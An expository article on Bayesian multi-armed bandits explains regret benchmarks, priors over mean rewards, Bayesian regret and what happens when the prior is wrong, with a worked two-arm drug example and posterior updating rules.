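# Bayesian bandits and Bayesian regret: what a prior over mean rewards does, and what happens when it is wrong

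## Bandit problems, mean rewards and regret

A multi-armed bandit problem is a model of repeated choice among options whose average payoffs the chooser does not know. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", American slang for a slot machine. A gambler faces a row of machines that look alike, but some pay better than others. The same model covers a doctor who picks a treatment for each new patient, or a website that picks a headline for each new visitor. In the Bayesian version, the chooser starts with a probability distribution over the average payoffs, called the prior.

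### Choosing, seeing and earning

*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) describes the standard protocol. A learner has K options, called arms, and T rounds, and knows both numbers. In round t, the learner picks an arm a_t and receives a reward between 0 and 1, drawn independently from that arm's reward distribution. Each arm has its own distribution, which stays the same in every round. The learner doesn't know the distributions and sees only the reward of the arm it picked.

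Bandit problems are hard because the learner sees only the reward of the arm it plays. A doctor who gives a patient one drug never finds out how that patient would have fared on another, whereas an investor who buys one stock can look up how all the others did. A learner that only ever plays arm 1 cannot discover that arm 2 is better. It has to explore, which means playing arms to gain information, but this can take rounds away from exploiting, which means playing the arm that looks best so far.

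A crude method gives an idea of how much reward this conflict can lose. With two arms, the learner plays each one N times, then commits to the one with the higher average for all remaining rounds. Playing the worse arm N times can lose up to N in reward. But a small N makes the averages noisy. After N plays, an average is within about √(log T / N) of the true mean with high probability, so the learner may commit to an arm that is worse by roughly that amount and lose that much in every later round. The total loss is then about N + T·√(log T / N). Slivkins balances the two terms by setting N near T^(2/3), so the loss also grows about as fast as T^(2/3). Learners that adjust their exploration to the rewards they see can do considerably better.

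### Gaps and regret

For most purposes, only the means of the reward distributions matter. The mean reward of arm a is μ(a), and the mean reward vector μ = (μ(1), …, μ(K)) is a point in the cube [0,1]^K. Bernoulli rewards are 1 with some probability and 0 otherwise, so an arm's mean equals its probability of giving a reward of 1, and the vector determines every arm's reward distribution. A particular bandit problem is called an instance, and its mean reward vector is enough to identify it. The largest entry of μ is μ*, and the gap of arm a is Δ(a) = μ* − μ(a).

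Total reward alone is a poor yardstick, because some instances have more to offer than others. A learner that earns 0.3 per round is doing as well as anyone could expect if the best arm has mean 0.3, and badly if the best arm has mean 0.9. Regret corrects for this by comparing the learner with someone who knew the best arm and played it throughout:

R(T) = T·μ* − Σ μ(a_t), summed over the rounds t = 1, …, T.

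Since the learner's choices depend on the luck of earlier rewards, R(T) is itself random. Results normally concern its expectation, and "regret" without qualification means expected regret. Grouping the rounds by arm gives an equivalent formula:

E[R(T)] = Σ Δ(a)·E[N_a(T)], summed over the arms,

where N_a(T) is the number of times the learner plays arm a. To bound regret is therefore to bound how often the learner plays each inferior arm.

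The formula uses the arms' means rather than the rewards actually drawn, so a lucky streak does not lower the learner's regret. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, give a practical reason for this choice. Comparing the learner with whichever arm happened to have the highest total reward over the T draws would add chance fluctuations of order √T to the measure. These would obscure a good learner's regret against the means, which can be as small as a multiple of log T.

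### Two benchmarks for an unknown instance

The literature has two standard answers to how small regret can be on a fixed, unknown instance with no prior, and they look quite different.

Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved in 1985 that on any given instance regret must eventually grow at least as fast as log T. For Bernoulli rewards, in the version that Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi present, regret divided by ln T is in the long run at least

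Σ Δ(a) / kl(μ(a), μ*), summed over the arms with a positive gap.

Here kl(p, q) = p·ln(p/q) + (1−p)·ln((1−p)/(1−q)) is the KL divergence between coins that land heads with probabilities p and q. It is the average log-likelihood ratio per toss when p is the true probability, so it measures how quickly tosses provide evidence against q. The theorem covers only learners that, on every instance, play each inferior arm a number of times that grows more slowly than any positive power of T. Some such condition is needed because a learner that always plays arm 1 has no regret on instances where arm 1 is best.

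The proof compares the original instance with a second one, in which one inferior arm's mean is raised to just above μ* and the other arms are unchanged. Suppose the learner has played this arm fewer than about ln T / kl(μ(a), μ*) times. Then the second instance would have produced such data with a probability that exceeds 1/T by a factor of some small power of T. But this arm is the best one in the second instance, so the learner would be playing a worse arm in almost all of the T rounds. Playing worse arms that often, with that probability, violates the condition. The learner must therefore play the arm at least about ln T / kl(μ(a), μ*) times, and each play adds Δ(a) to the regret.

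Simple algorithms come close to this bound. One of them, Successive Elimination, plays the remaining arms in turn and drops an arm once its confidence interval lies entirely below another's. Slivkins shows that it drops an arm with gap Δ after at most about log T / Δ² plays, so the loss on that arm is at most about log T / Δ. The constant multiplying log T is therefore large when the gap is small, because similar arms take more plays to tell apart.

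The other benchmark is worst-case regret, the learner's largest regret over all instances with T held fixed. At best, it grows as √(KT). For rewards between 0 and 1, every learner has regret of at least (1/20)·min{√(KT), T} on some instance, a bound from earlier work that Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2016) re-derive in *Explore First, Exploit Next*. MOSS, a 2009 algorithm by Jean-Yves Audibert and Sébastien Bubeck, attains √(KT) up to a constant factor. The rate is still commonly used as a benchmark; for example, *Toward the Optimal Regret-Instability Trade-off in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) builds on a version of it for Gaussian rewards.

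Slivkins proves the √(KT) lower bound with a family of K instances. In instance j, arm j gives reward 1 with probability (1+ε)/2, and every other arm gives reward 1 with probability 1/2. Telling a coin with this bias from a fair one takes on the order of 1/ε² tosses, so finding the good arm takes on the order of K/ε² rounds. If the good arm is picked at random and T is smaller than a suitable constant times K/ε², the learner chooses a wrong arm with probability at least 1/12 in every round. Each wrong choice adds ε/2 to the expected regret, so the total over T rounds is at least εT/24. The largest ε that the condition on T allows is proportional to √(K/T), which makes this bound proportional to √(KT).

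The two rates are compatible because they differ in whether the instance or T is fixed first. For the log T rate, we fix the instance and then let T grow, so any gap, however small, eventually becomes detectable. For the √(KT) rate, we fix T and then choose an instance whose gaps are just too small to detect in T rounds. For a larger T, the hard instance has smaller gaps.

With two arms, the regret bound that depends on the gap Δ also gives a worst-case bound. Playing the worse arm in every round loses ΔT, and a sensible learner need not lose more than about log T / Δ. The first quantity is small when the gap is tiny, because the arms are nearly equally good, and the second is small when the gap is wide, because the learner can quickly tell the arms apart. The smaller of the two is largest at a gap near √(log T / T), where both equal √(T·log T). Slivkins does the same calculation for K arms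 and gets √(KT·log T), within a logarithmic factor of the lower bound.

The gap and T together determine which benchmark is informative. For two Bernoulli arms with means 0.6 and 0.5, the Lai–Robbins constant is 0.1 / kl(0.5, 0.6), about 4.9, so at T = 10,000 the formula gives a regret of about 45. If the means are 0.51 and 0.5 instead, the constant rises to about 50 and the formula gives about 460, yet a learner that played the worse arm in every round would have a regret of only 100. The theorem concerns the limit of large T, and 10,000 rounds are too few for it to describe this instance.

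Garivier and colleagues proved that regret generally grows almost in proportion to T at first, while the learner still plays all arms about equally. Differences then start to show during a transition, and the logarithmic phase comes after that. In their simulation of six Bernoulli arms, with means from 0.005 to 0.05, a standard algorithm's average regret over 500 runs stayed below the asymptotic lower bound unless T was extremely large. They warn that applications may never reach the logarithmic phase, especially when there are many arms. *Mathematics of statistical sequential decision-making* (2024) points out that a learner can have the best possible log T constant and still do poorly in the worst case, or the reverse.

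### A prior over mean reward vectors

Neither benchmark accounts for the knowledge that some mean reward vectors are more plausible than others, though people who run bandit problems often have such knowledge. For example, a publisher that has tested thousands of headlines would not expect 90 per cent of visitors to click on the next one. A prior expresses this knowledge as a probability distribution over [0,1]^K.

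The simplest prior is a finite list of vectors with weights that add up to 1. With two arms, the list might hold (0.6, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.6), each with weight 1/2. A learner with this prior knows both means but not which arm has which. Evidence that arm 1 has the higher mean is therefore also evidence that arm 2 has the lower one, even if the learner has never played arm 2. Bubeck and Liu (2013), in *Prior-free and prior-dependent regret bounds for Thompson Sampling*, give the general form of this case as their typical example of a prior that makes the arms dependent. In that form, the reward distributions are known up to a permutation. The proof of the √(KT) bound also used a list like this, with K vectors of weight 1/K each.

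When the possible means fill a continuous range, a density replaces the weights. Any single vector then has probability zero, and integrating the density over a region gives the region's probability. Under the uniform density on the unit square, for example, a region's probability is its area. Arm 2 is then better than arm 1 with probability 1/2, and the two means lie within 0.1 of each other with probability 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. The uniform density also makes the arms independent, so rewards from one give no information about the other. Slivkins develops the theory for finite lists to avoid integrals, but the definitions carry over to densities. With either kind of prior, Bayesian regret is the average regret over instances drawn from the prior, rather than the regret on the worst instance.

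Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi count Thompson (1933), *On the likelihood that one unknown probability exceeds another*, as the very first paper on bandits, and it already used a prior. Thompson studied how small samples from different treatments can guide further research. He put a uniform prior on each treatment's success probability and chose between treatments by random draws from the updated distributions, a rule now known as Thompson sampling. Robbins (1952), in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, used no prior. He imagined two coins of unknown bias and a dollar for each head, and judged a rule by how much less it earned per toss than always using the better coin. Staying with a coin after heads and switching after tails loses at most 17.2 cents per toss in the long run, whatever the biases, while picking a coin at random and sticking to it can lose 50. He also described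 a rule that tosses the coin with the better average so far, except on preset and increasingly rare tosses reserved for each coin. Its loss per toss shrinks to zero for any two coins. In 1979 John Gittins returned to using a prior and showed that, with independent arms and discounted future rewards, the optimal choice can be found from an index computed separately for each arm. Bubeck and Liu distinguish the two approaches by noting that with a known prior, finding the best strategy is in principle a matter of computation, whereas Robbins's approach requires low regret on every instance and so poses a problem of learning.

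### A two-arm example

An example with two arms and two possible instances shows most of what a prior does. Arm 1 gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5, and the learner knows this. Arm 2 gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 in the good case or 0.3 in the bad case, and the learner does not know which case holds. Its prior assigns probability 0.1 to the good case and 0.9 to the bad case. Arm 1 could be an established treatment with a long record, and arm 2 a new drug from a line of research in which nine out of ten candidates turn out to be worse than that treatment.

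| Instance | Prior weight | Mean reward vector | Best arm | Gap of the other arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.1 | (0.5, 0.9) | Arm 2 | 0.4 |
| Bad | 0.9 | (0.5, 0.3) | Arm 1 | 0.2 |

In the good instance, every play of arm 1 adds 0.4 to the regret, and in the bad instance, every play of arm 2 adds 0.2. The learner already knows arm 1's success probability, so only plays of arm 2 can reveal which instance it faces.

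## Bayesian regret and the sampling assumption

In the two-arm example, a learner that never tries the new drug does well in the bad instance and poorly in the good one. To judge its rule by a single number, we need a way to combine the two regrets. Bayesian regret averages them, giving each instance its prior probability as weight:

BR(T) = E_{μ∼P}[ E[R(T) | μ] ].

The formula averages twice. The inner average holds the instance μ fixed and is taken over the random rewards and any random choices by the learner. This gives the ordinary regret on μ, which Bubeck and Liu call individual regret. The outer average is over instances, weighted by P.

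### The example over 100 rounds

Suppose the learner plays 100 rounds. Always playing arm 1 gives a regret of 0.4 per round in the good instance, or 40 in total, and 0 in the bad instance, so its Bayesian regret is 0.1·40 + 0.9·0 = 4. Always playing arm 2 gives a total regret of 0 in the good instance and 20 in the bad one, so its Bayesian regret is 0.1·0 + 0.9·20 = 18. Both rules ignore the rewards, so the regret in each instance is not random and the inner average leaves it unchanged.

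The regret of a rule that learns also depends on luck. A learner might play arm 2 five times, keep it for the remaining 95 rounds if at least four of the five plays gave a reward, and otherwise switch to arm 1. In the good instance, arm 2 passes this trial with probability 0.919. If it fails, the learner spends 95 rounds on the worse arm and has a regret of 38, so the average regret is 3.1. In the bad instance, the five trial plays add 1 to the regret, and arm 2 usually fails. If it passes, which happens with probability 0.031, the regret over the whole run is 20, so the average regret is 1.6.

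| Rule | Regret, good instance | Regret, bad instance | Bayesian regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always arm 1 | 40 | 0 | 4 |
| Always arm 2 | 0 | 20 | 18 |
| Five-play trial of arm 2 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

The trial rule's Bayesian regret of 1.7 is an average over both kinds of chance. In any single run, the regret is 0, 1, 20 or 38.

The ranking of the rules depends on the prior weights. If the good case has probability q, always playing arm 1 has Bayesian regret 40q and always playing arm 2 has 20(1 − q), so the first rule has lower regret only when q is below 1/3.

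### What the sampling assumption contains

Bayesian regret describes what happens in actual runs if the instance is drawn at random from P. Most theorems on Bayesian bandits also assume that the learner knows P. This sampling assumption has several parts, and each can fail without the others.

The sampling assumption is partly that the mean reward vector is drawn once, before the first round, and stays fixed for the whole run. A drug that stops working when the disease becomes resistant to it violates this. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* (2023) handles such cases with a prior over sequences of conditions, one condition per round, so the best arm can change during the run.

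The draw must also follow P, so that an instance with prior weight 0.1 has a 10 per cent chance of occurring. These two parts are enough to make Bayesian regret the learner's expected loss, even if the learner has no access to P.

To update its prior correctly, the learner must know P and the reward family, meaning the reward distribution that goes with each possible mean. The mean determines the whole distribution for Bernoulli rewards, but for Gaussian rewards the learner also needs to know the variance. A learner that underestimates the variance will infer too much from a few rewards, even if its prior over the means is exactly right.

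*Meta-Learning Bandit Policies by Gradient Ascent* (Kveton, Mladenov and colleagues, 2020) still assumes that instances are drawn from P, but not that the learner knows P. The learner instead gets a sample of instances from P, and the goal is high average reward on new instances from P. Kveton and colleagues consider the usual Bayesian assumptions hard to verify in practice.

### A population of problems or a belief about one

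The formula for Bayesian regret needs only a probability distribution, but people commonly interpret that distribution in two ways. The answer to whether the prior is correct depends on the interpretation.

In the population reading, P gives how often each instance occurs among many problems of the same kind. Kveton and colleagues use this setup, in which the learner meets instances drawn independently from P. A company that tests one new drug after another could read the weight 0.1 as the share of candidates that beat the established treatment. If it used the trial rule every time, its average loss would approach 1.7 per test. Whether the prior is correct is then a factual question, and past tests can provide evidence for or against it.

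Such a claim always refers to a particular population. Suppose the company starts to screen its candidates in the laboratory, and 30 per cent of those that pass are good. The old prior still describes all candidates, but it is wrong for the ones that now reach patients. Always playing arm 1 has a Bayesian regret of 12 in the new population, compared with 4 under the old prior.

In the belief reading, there may be only one problem. The drug is either good or bad, it was not drawn from a distribution, and the weight 0.1 is the learner's degree of confidence that it is good. Bayesian regret is then the loss the learner expects before the first round. The learner expects a loss of 4 from always playing arm 1, while a colleague who thinks the two cases equally likely would expect 20. Both have calculated correctly, and one trial of one drug will not show whose probability was right.

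If the learner also uses its own belief to evaluate the result, the prior is correct almost by definition, because it only has to represent what the learner believes. The learner can then choose between rules by picking the one with the lowest expected loss under that prior. Bayesian regret is much less useful to someone who does not share the belief and wants to know how large the regret can be on the instance that actually holds. It limits that regret only to the extent that the prior gave the instance weight.

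### From the average to a single instance or run

The limit follows from the definition. Regret against the arms' means is never negative, so no instance can offset another instance's regret in the average. If an instance has prior probability p, it contributes p times its regret to BR(T), and this contribution cannot exceed the total. Hence

regret on that instance ≤ BR(T) / p.

For the rule that always plays arm 1, the bound in the good instance is 4/0.1 = 40, which equals its regret there. For the trial rule, the bound is about 17, while the actual regret is 3.1. The bound for an instance is exact if and only if all the Bayesian regret comes from that instance.

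When the prior puts fixed weights on a finite list of instances, the bound implies that the regret on each instance grows no faster than BR(T), although the constant may be very large for an instance with a tiny weight. If the prior has a density instead, every single mean vector has probability zero, so the bound is useful only for regions. The average regret over a region of probability p is at most BR(T)/p. A learner could have regret T throughout a region of probability 1/√T, and this would add only √T to its Bayesian regret.

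Markov's inequality gives a similar bound for single runs. For any c > 0,

Pr(R(T) ≥ c) ≤ BR(T) / c,

where the probability covers the draw of the instance, the rewards and the learner's own random choices. For the trial rule, the chance of losing 20 or more is therefore at most 1.7/20, or about 9 per cent. The true figure is 3.6 per cent. In the population reading, this is a bound on the share of runs that go badly.

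Equivalently, the regret is at most BR(T)/δ with probability at least 1 − δ. This guarantee is weak when δ is small, because a bound that covers all but one run in a thousand has to be a thousand times BR(T). Many algorithms have a much better bound that grows only with log(1/δ), and one might hope that a correct prior gives Thompson sampling such a bound too.

Takeno and Iwazaki (2026), in *On Regret Bounds of Thompson Sampling for Bayesian Optimization*, proved that in general it does not. They study Gaussian-process Thompson sampling, in which the prior makes the arms' mean rewards jointly Gaussian. Their counterexample has just two arms. Each mean has prior mean 0 and variance 1, the correlation between them is 1/2, and the reward noise has variance 1. The learner knows all of this, and the prior is correct. Even so, for every T above e,

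Pr(R(T) ≥ T/2) ≥ c₁ / T^17,

with a positive constant c₁.

The proof constructs an unlucky run from three events. First, the prior draw gives arm 1 a mean of at least 4√(log T) and arm 2 a mean at least 1 higher. Second, the noise never pulls the running average of arm 1's rewards down by more than 1. Third, the learner plays arm 1 in each of the first T/2 rounds, so its regret is at least T/2. Once the learner has started with arm 1, the third event is likely because the prior correlates the two arms: given arm 1's mean, the expected mean of arm 2 is half as large. High rewards from arm 1 therefore make arm 2 look much worse than arm 1, and the posterior draws hardly ever favour it. The learner updates correctly from its prior, but this instance is very improbable under that prior.

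This excludes a bound that grows with log(1/δ). If δ is slightly below c₁/T^17, then log(1/δ) is about 17·log T, so a bound of order √T times such logarithms would be far below T/2 for large T. The bound would have to hold with probability 1 − δ, but the regret reaches T/2 with probability greater than δ.

The result matters little in practice, as Takeno and Iwazaki point out. At T = 100, the factor 1/T^17 is 10^−34. The construction also needs means that can be arbitrarily large, so it does not carry over directly to means between 0 and 1. The result does settle a theoretical question on which the literature was inconsistent. Two papers from 2025 had reported bounds that depend logarithmically on 1/δ, and Takeno and Iwazaki identify a step in each that may fail.

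They also improve on Markov's inequality by bounding the average of the squared regret, which reduces the factor 1/δ to 1/√δ but adds a logarithmic factor in T. For δ = 0.01, this replaces a factor of 100 with a factor of 10. They leave open whether 1/√δ is the best possible. Changing the algorithm may also improve the dependence on δ. *High-Probability Regret Bounds for Feel-Good Thompson Sampling* (2026) obtains a logarithmic dependence for a variant that gives more posterior weight to reward functions with a high best reward. Those bounds concern contextual bandits, in which the learner sees some information before each choice.

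### Worst-case bounds and random instances

A bound on worst-case regret is also a bound on Bayesian regret. If a learner's regret is at most B on every instance in a class, its average regret under any prior on that class is also at most B, even if the learner doesn't know the prior. MOSS, for example, has Bayesian regret of order √(KT) under every prior on [0,1]^K. The class must contain the instances that the prior can generate. Lattimore and Szepesvári (2019), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring*, note that they cannot directly use worst-case results for fixed reward distributions, because their priors generate conditions that change over time.

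Low Bayesian regret does not guarantee low regret in every instance. If the good drug has prior probability 0.001 instead of 0.1, always playing arm 1 has a Bayesian regret of 0.04, but its regret in the good instance is still 40. Whether this matters depends on the purpose. Kveton and colleagues, in turn, criticise the worst-case approach for improving performance on hard instances, however unlikely they are, while neglecting easy ones that may be common.

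To prove a lower bound on worst-case regret, it is enough to find one prior under which every learner has high Bayesian regret. Bayesian regret is an average over instances, and an average cannot exceed its largest term. So if, under some prior, every learner has Bayesian regret of at least B, then every learner has regret of at least B on at least one instance.

The proof of the √(KT) lower bound is of this kind, since the good arm is chosen at random. This simplifies the argument, because there is no need to find a bad instance for each algorithm. It is also enough to consider deterministic algorithms. A randomised algorithm is equivalent to a random choice among deterministic ones, so under a fixed prior its regret is an average of theirs and cannot be lower than the regret of the best one.

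The argument also applies to learners that know the prior, so it gives more than a worst-case bound. Bubeck and Liu use it to show that, for some priors, every algorithm has Bayesian regret of at least √(KT)/20. Knowing the correct prior therefore cannot guarantee a better rate than √(KT) across all priors. However, the difficult prior depends on T.

High regret on one instance gives only a weak lower bound on average regret. If a learner has regret H on one of n instances, its Bayesian regret under the uniform prior over those instances is at least H/n, which is close to zero when n is large.

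### The hardest prior

The minimax regret is the lowest worst-case regret that any learner can achieve. The argument from random instances shows that it is at least as large as the best achievable Bayesian regret under any prior. Under suitable conditions, the hardest prior closes the gap completely:

min over learners of the worst-case regret = max over priors of the lowest achievable Bayesian regret.

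To see how this works, suppose the learner may use only the two constant rules from the example. If the prior puts probability q on the good instance, the learner's best Bayesian regret is the smaller of 40q and 20(1 − q). This is largest at q = 1/3, where both equal 13.3. A learner with no prior can pick an arm at random before the first round and play it throughout, choosing arm 1 with probability 1/3 and arm 2 with probability 2/3. Its expected regret is then 13.3 in both instances, so its worst-case regret equals the best Bayesian regret under the hardest prior.

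Without randomisation, the lowest worst-case regret from these rules is 20. A rule that is optimal under a hardest prior does not necessarily minimise worst-case regret. At q = 1/3 both constant rules are Bayes-optimal, but regret can reach 40 under one and 20 under the other. Only the right mixture of the two limits it to 13.3.

The general result rests on John von Neumann's minimax theorem for games in which one player's loss is the other's gain. Here one player picks a learner and the other, "nature", picks an instance. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* applies the theorem to a finite set of instances with finitely many possible outcomes per round. A learner that does not randomise is then one of finitely many rules from histories to arms, so the game is a finite table of regrets with a row for each rule and a column for each instance. A randomised learner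 is a probability distribution over the rows and a prior is a probability distribution over the columns, so von Neumann's theorem gives the equality.

Other versions of the theorem cover infinite sets of instances. *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (2021) proves the equality when the learner has finitely many options, rewards are bounded and each instance can produce only countably many outcomes. If "max" and "min" are read as limits where no exact optimum exists, the result covers K-armed Bernoulli bandits with any mean vector in [0,1]^K. The paper uses these conditions for simplicity and says that far weaker ones should suffice.

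Lattimore and Szepesvári require only a finite set of actions, but their result concerns a different class of problems, in which an adversary fixes the whole sequence of outcomes in advance and priors are distributions over such sequences. They first prove that under every prior some learner has Bayesian regret of at most √(2KT). They then use the equality to conclude that some learner has worst-case regret within the same bound, which is half the best previous bound for adversarial bandits. The proof shows that such a learner exists but does not construct one.

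For two arms, a hardest prior can be computed numerically. Kolnogorov (2017) does this for Gaussian rewards with variance 1 in *Batch Data Processing and Gaussian Two-Armed Bandit*. Symmetry narrows the search to priors that are unchanged by swapping the arms. Swapping the arms' labels turns any prior into an equally hard one, and an even mixture of the two is at least as hard as either, because telling the learner which prior produced the instance could only help it. By a similar argument, the prior can spread the common level of the two means evenly over an ever wider range, so that a high reward from one arm gives little information about which arm is better.

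Kolnogorov then assumes that the gap has a single size and that each arm is equally likely to be the better one. The Bayesian regret peaks when the gap is about 3.2/√T, where the best learner loses about 0.65·√T. The calculation lets the learner switch arms only between 50 equal batches, which raises the regret by about 2 per cent.

For Bernoulli rewards, Kolnogorov reports older bounds that put the minimax regret with two arms between 0.306·√T and 0.376·√T for large T. At T = 10,000, this is a regret of 31 to 38. The general lower bound of √(KT)/20 gives 7, so it grows at the right rate but its constant is several times too small.

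Similar priors turn up in related problems. *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found the highest Bayesian regret at priors that are the same for both arms in computations for two-armed Bernoulli bandits. *Selecting the Best Arm in One-Shot Multi-Arm RCTs* (2025) studies trials that assign all treatments at once and then recommend one of them. With J treatments, the hardest prior has J possible instances, one for each treatment. In a bandit problem, too, a hard prior has to make the arms difficult to tell apart at the scale that matters for T rounds. A prior based on past headlines or past drugs need not do this, and the Bayesian regret under it may be far below the minimax value.

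### Bayesian algorithms and Bayesian evaluations

A bandit algorithm and its evaluation can each be Bayesian, independently of the other. A Bayesian algorithm updates a prior and uses the posterior to pick arms, while a Bayesian evaluation averages regret over instances drawn from a prior.

Kaufmann (2016), in *On Bayesian index policies for sequential resource allocation*, evaluates the Bayesian algorithm Bayes-UCB by its regret on each fixed instance rather than by its average regret over the prior. Bayes-UCB ranks the arms by an upper quantile of each arm's posterior, so an arm can rank highly because it looks good or because the learner is still unsure about it. Kaufmann proved that for a large class of priors, the algorithm's regret on each instance attains the Lai–Robbins constant as T grows, provided the reward distributions belong to a one-parameter exponential family, such as the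 Bernoulli distributions. The result does not assume that the instance was drawn from the prior, so the prior can be treated as part of the algorithm's design, like a step size or a confidence level.

A prior can still affect such a guarantee. The bounds in *High-Probability Regret Bounds for Feel-Good Thompson Sampling* depend on how much prior probability lies near the true reward function, much as the bound BR(T)/p depends on p, the prior weight of the true instance.

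Conversely, Kveton and colleagues apply a Bayesian evaluation to algorithms that may contain no prior. One of their examples is the ε-greedy rule, which plays the arm with the best average so far but picks an arm at random with probability ε. Their method simulates the rule on instances sampled from P, estimates how the average reward would change with ε, adjusts ε to raise it, and repeats. The tuned rule never computes a posterior, but its exploration suits the instances that P tends to produce. The method does not guarantee finding the best possible rule for P, but it is more general and needs less computation.

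Bayesian regret averages over instances drawn from a distribution P, while a Bayesian learner makes its choices using its own prior P′. The sampling assumption is that P′ = P. Under this assumption, Thompson sampling has a Bayesian regret bound of order √(KT) for every prior, but the regret can be much larger when the prior is misspecified.

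## How the prior becomes a posterior and a choice of arm

In each round, a Bayesian learner picks an arm using its current probabilities for the mean reward vectors, then revises those probabilities based on the reward. Probability theory determines the revision, so two learners with the same prior and the same data end up with the same posterior, but they can still choose very different arms.

### Updating on one reward

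Suppose the learner gives the vector μ a weight p(μ), plays arm a and receives the reward r. If μ is the true vector, this reward has probability L(r | μ(a)), known as its likelihood. The probability that μ is true and the reward is r is therefore p(μ)·L(r | μ(a)). Dividing by the total over all vectors makes the weights add up to 1 again:

new weight of μ = p(μ)·L(r | μ(a)) / Σ p(μ′)·L(r | μ′(a)), summed over all vectors μ′.

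This is Bayes' rule, and the new weights form the posterior. If the prior has a density, an integral replaces the sum.

With only two instances, odds are easier to work with because the total cancels. In the new drug example, the odds of the good instance start at 1 to 9. A success on arm 2 has probability 0.9 in the good instance and 0.3 in the bad one, so it multiplies the odds by 3. A failure has probability 0.1 in the good instance and 0.7 in the bad one, so it divides the odds by 7. A reward from arm 1 is equally likely in both instances, so it leaves the odds unchanged.

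| Results on arm 2 so far | Odds of "good" | Weight of "good" | Expected mean of arm 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 9 | 0.100 | 0.36 |
| One success | 1 to 3 | 0.250 | 0.45 |
| Two successes | 1 to 1 | 0.500 | 0.60 |
| One failure | 1 to 63 | 0.016 | 0.31 |
| One success, one failure | 1 to 21 | 0.045 | 0.33 |

Before the first play of arm 2, the learner assigns probability 0.36 to a success. A success would raise the weight of the good instance to 0.25, and a failure would lower it to 1/64. Weighted by their probabilities, these two values average 0.1, which is the weight before the play. For every prior and every arm, a play can change the learner's probabilities, but the learner's expected change is zero.

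### Data that someone else collected

Bayes' rule as written above has no term for how the learner chose arm a, though a full derivation would include one. Suppose that after the history H, the learner picks arm a with probability π(a | H). The probability that μ is true, the learner picks a, and the reward is r is then p(μ)·π(a | H)·L(r | μ(a)). The learner doesn't know μ and can react only to H, so π(a | H) is the same for every μ. It cancels because it multiplies the numerator and every term of the sum in the denominator.

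Slivkins proves by induction that the same holds for a whole history. A greedy learner, a cautious learner and one that picks arms at random will all have the same posterior if they produce the same sequence of arms and rewards. The order of the rounds doesn't matter either. Once the learner has the posterior, it can discard the history and use the posterior as the prior for the next round.

The cancellation requires the complete history. Slivkins gives a counterexample for incomplete histories, adapted here to the new drug. A colleague reports only that arm 2 gave a success in round two. If the colleague played arm 1 in round one and had planned to switch whatever happened, the odds of the good instance are 1 to 3. If the colleague instead played arm 2 in round one and would have repeated it only after a success, the report implies two successes, and the odds are even. The colleague's rule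 affects the posterior because the choice in round two can reveal a reward that the report leaves out.

### Priors as imaginary observations

For some pairs of prior and reward distribution, the update reduces to simple arithmetic. The standard prior for a Bernoulli arm is the Beta distribution, whose density at a mean x is proportional to x^(α−1)·(1−x)^(β−1). A success has likelihood x and a failure has likelihood 1−x, so each reward raises one of the exponents by 1. After s successes and f failures,

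Beta(α, β) becomes Beta(α + s, β + f).

*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives the correct rule, which adds the number of failures to β. Slivkins's text has a misprint that adds the total number of plays instead. The tutorial also mentions that α and β are sometimes called pseudo-counts. The expected mean reward is α/(α+β), and Beta(1, 1) is the uniform density.

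The learner can therefore treat its prior as if it were data. The posterior mean (α + s)/(α + β + s + f) is the success rate in a record that combines the real plays with α + β imaginary ones. The priors Beta(3.6, 6.4) and Beta(36, 64) both have an expected mean of 0.36, but the first is equivalent to 10 imaginary plays and the second to 100. After 8 successes in 10 real plays, the expected mean is 0.58 under the first prior and 0.40 under the second.

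Gaussian rewards work in a similar way. Let an arm's mean have a Gaussian prior with mean m and variance s², and let the reward noise have a known variance σ². After n plays with average reward x̄, the posterior is again Gaussian, with

variance = 1 / (1/s² + n/σ²) and mean = (m/s² + n·x̄/σ²) · variance.

This prior has the same effect as σ²/s² imaginary plays with an average reward of m. If the noise variance is 1 and the prior variance is 0.25, the prior counts as much as four real plays. The posterior variance depends on the number of plays but not on the rewards, so a Gaussian posterior narrows at the same rate even if the rewards are far from m.

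### When one arm gives information about another

If the arms' means are independent under the prior, they remain independent under the posterior. The learner can then keep a separate distribution for each arm and, after each play, update only the distribution of the arm it played. With ten arms and 20 possible means for each, a joint distribution would need a weight for each of about 10^13 mean reward vectors, but with separate distributions an update changes only 20 weights.

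Correlated priors take more computation, but they let a single play give information about several arms. *Value Directed Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits with Structured Priors* (Cserna, Petrik and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of a shop that tests discounts. The shop doesn't know how many customers will buy at 5 or 10 per cent off, but it can safely assume that more will buy at 10. If few customers buy at 10 per cent off, the shop should also lower its estimate for 5 per cent, even if it has never offered that discount.

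Bubeck and Liu derive the posterior for their example of known means in an unknown order. With two Gaussian arms, means μ* and μ* − Δ, and noise of variance 1, a reward x from arm 1 adds

Δ·(x − (μ* − Δ/2))

to the logarithm of the odds that arm 1 is the better one. A reward from arm 2 subtracts the same expression. Any reward above the midpoint of the two means is thus evidence for the arm that gave it, and any reward below the midpoint is evidence for the other arm. On average, the log-odds move by Δ²/2 per round towards the truth, whichever arm the learner plays. The conflict between exploring and exploiting disappears, and the learner can simply play the arm that looks best.

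Dependence can also come from the rewards. In a simulation by Russo and colleagues, a commuter picks one of 184,756 routes each day and sees the travel time on every road in it. The roads' average times are independent under the prior, but weather and local traffic delay many roads on the same day. A learner that included these shared delays in its likelihood did substantially better than one that treated the roads' delays as independent. Both had the same prior over the average times, so the difference came from the reward model.

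### Greedy play

The simplest way to turn a posterior into a choice is greedy play, which picks the arm with the highest expected mean. This is optimal for a single round. In the example, arm 1 has an expected mean of 0.5 and arm 2 has 0.36, so a greedy learner plays arm 1. Playing arm 1 leaves the odds unchanged, so the learner makes the same choice in every round. Its Bayesian regret is 0.04 per round, even though its prior and all its updates are correct.

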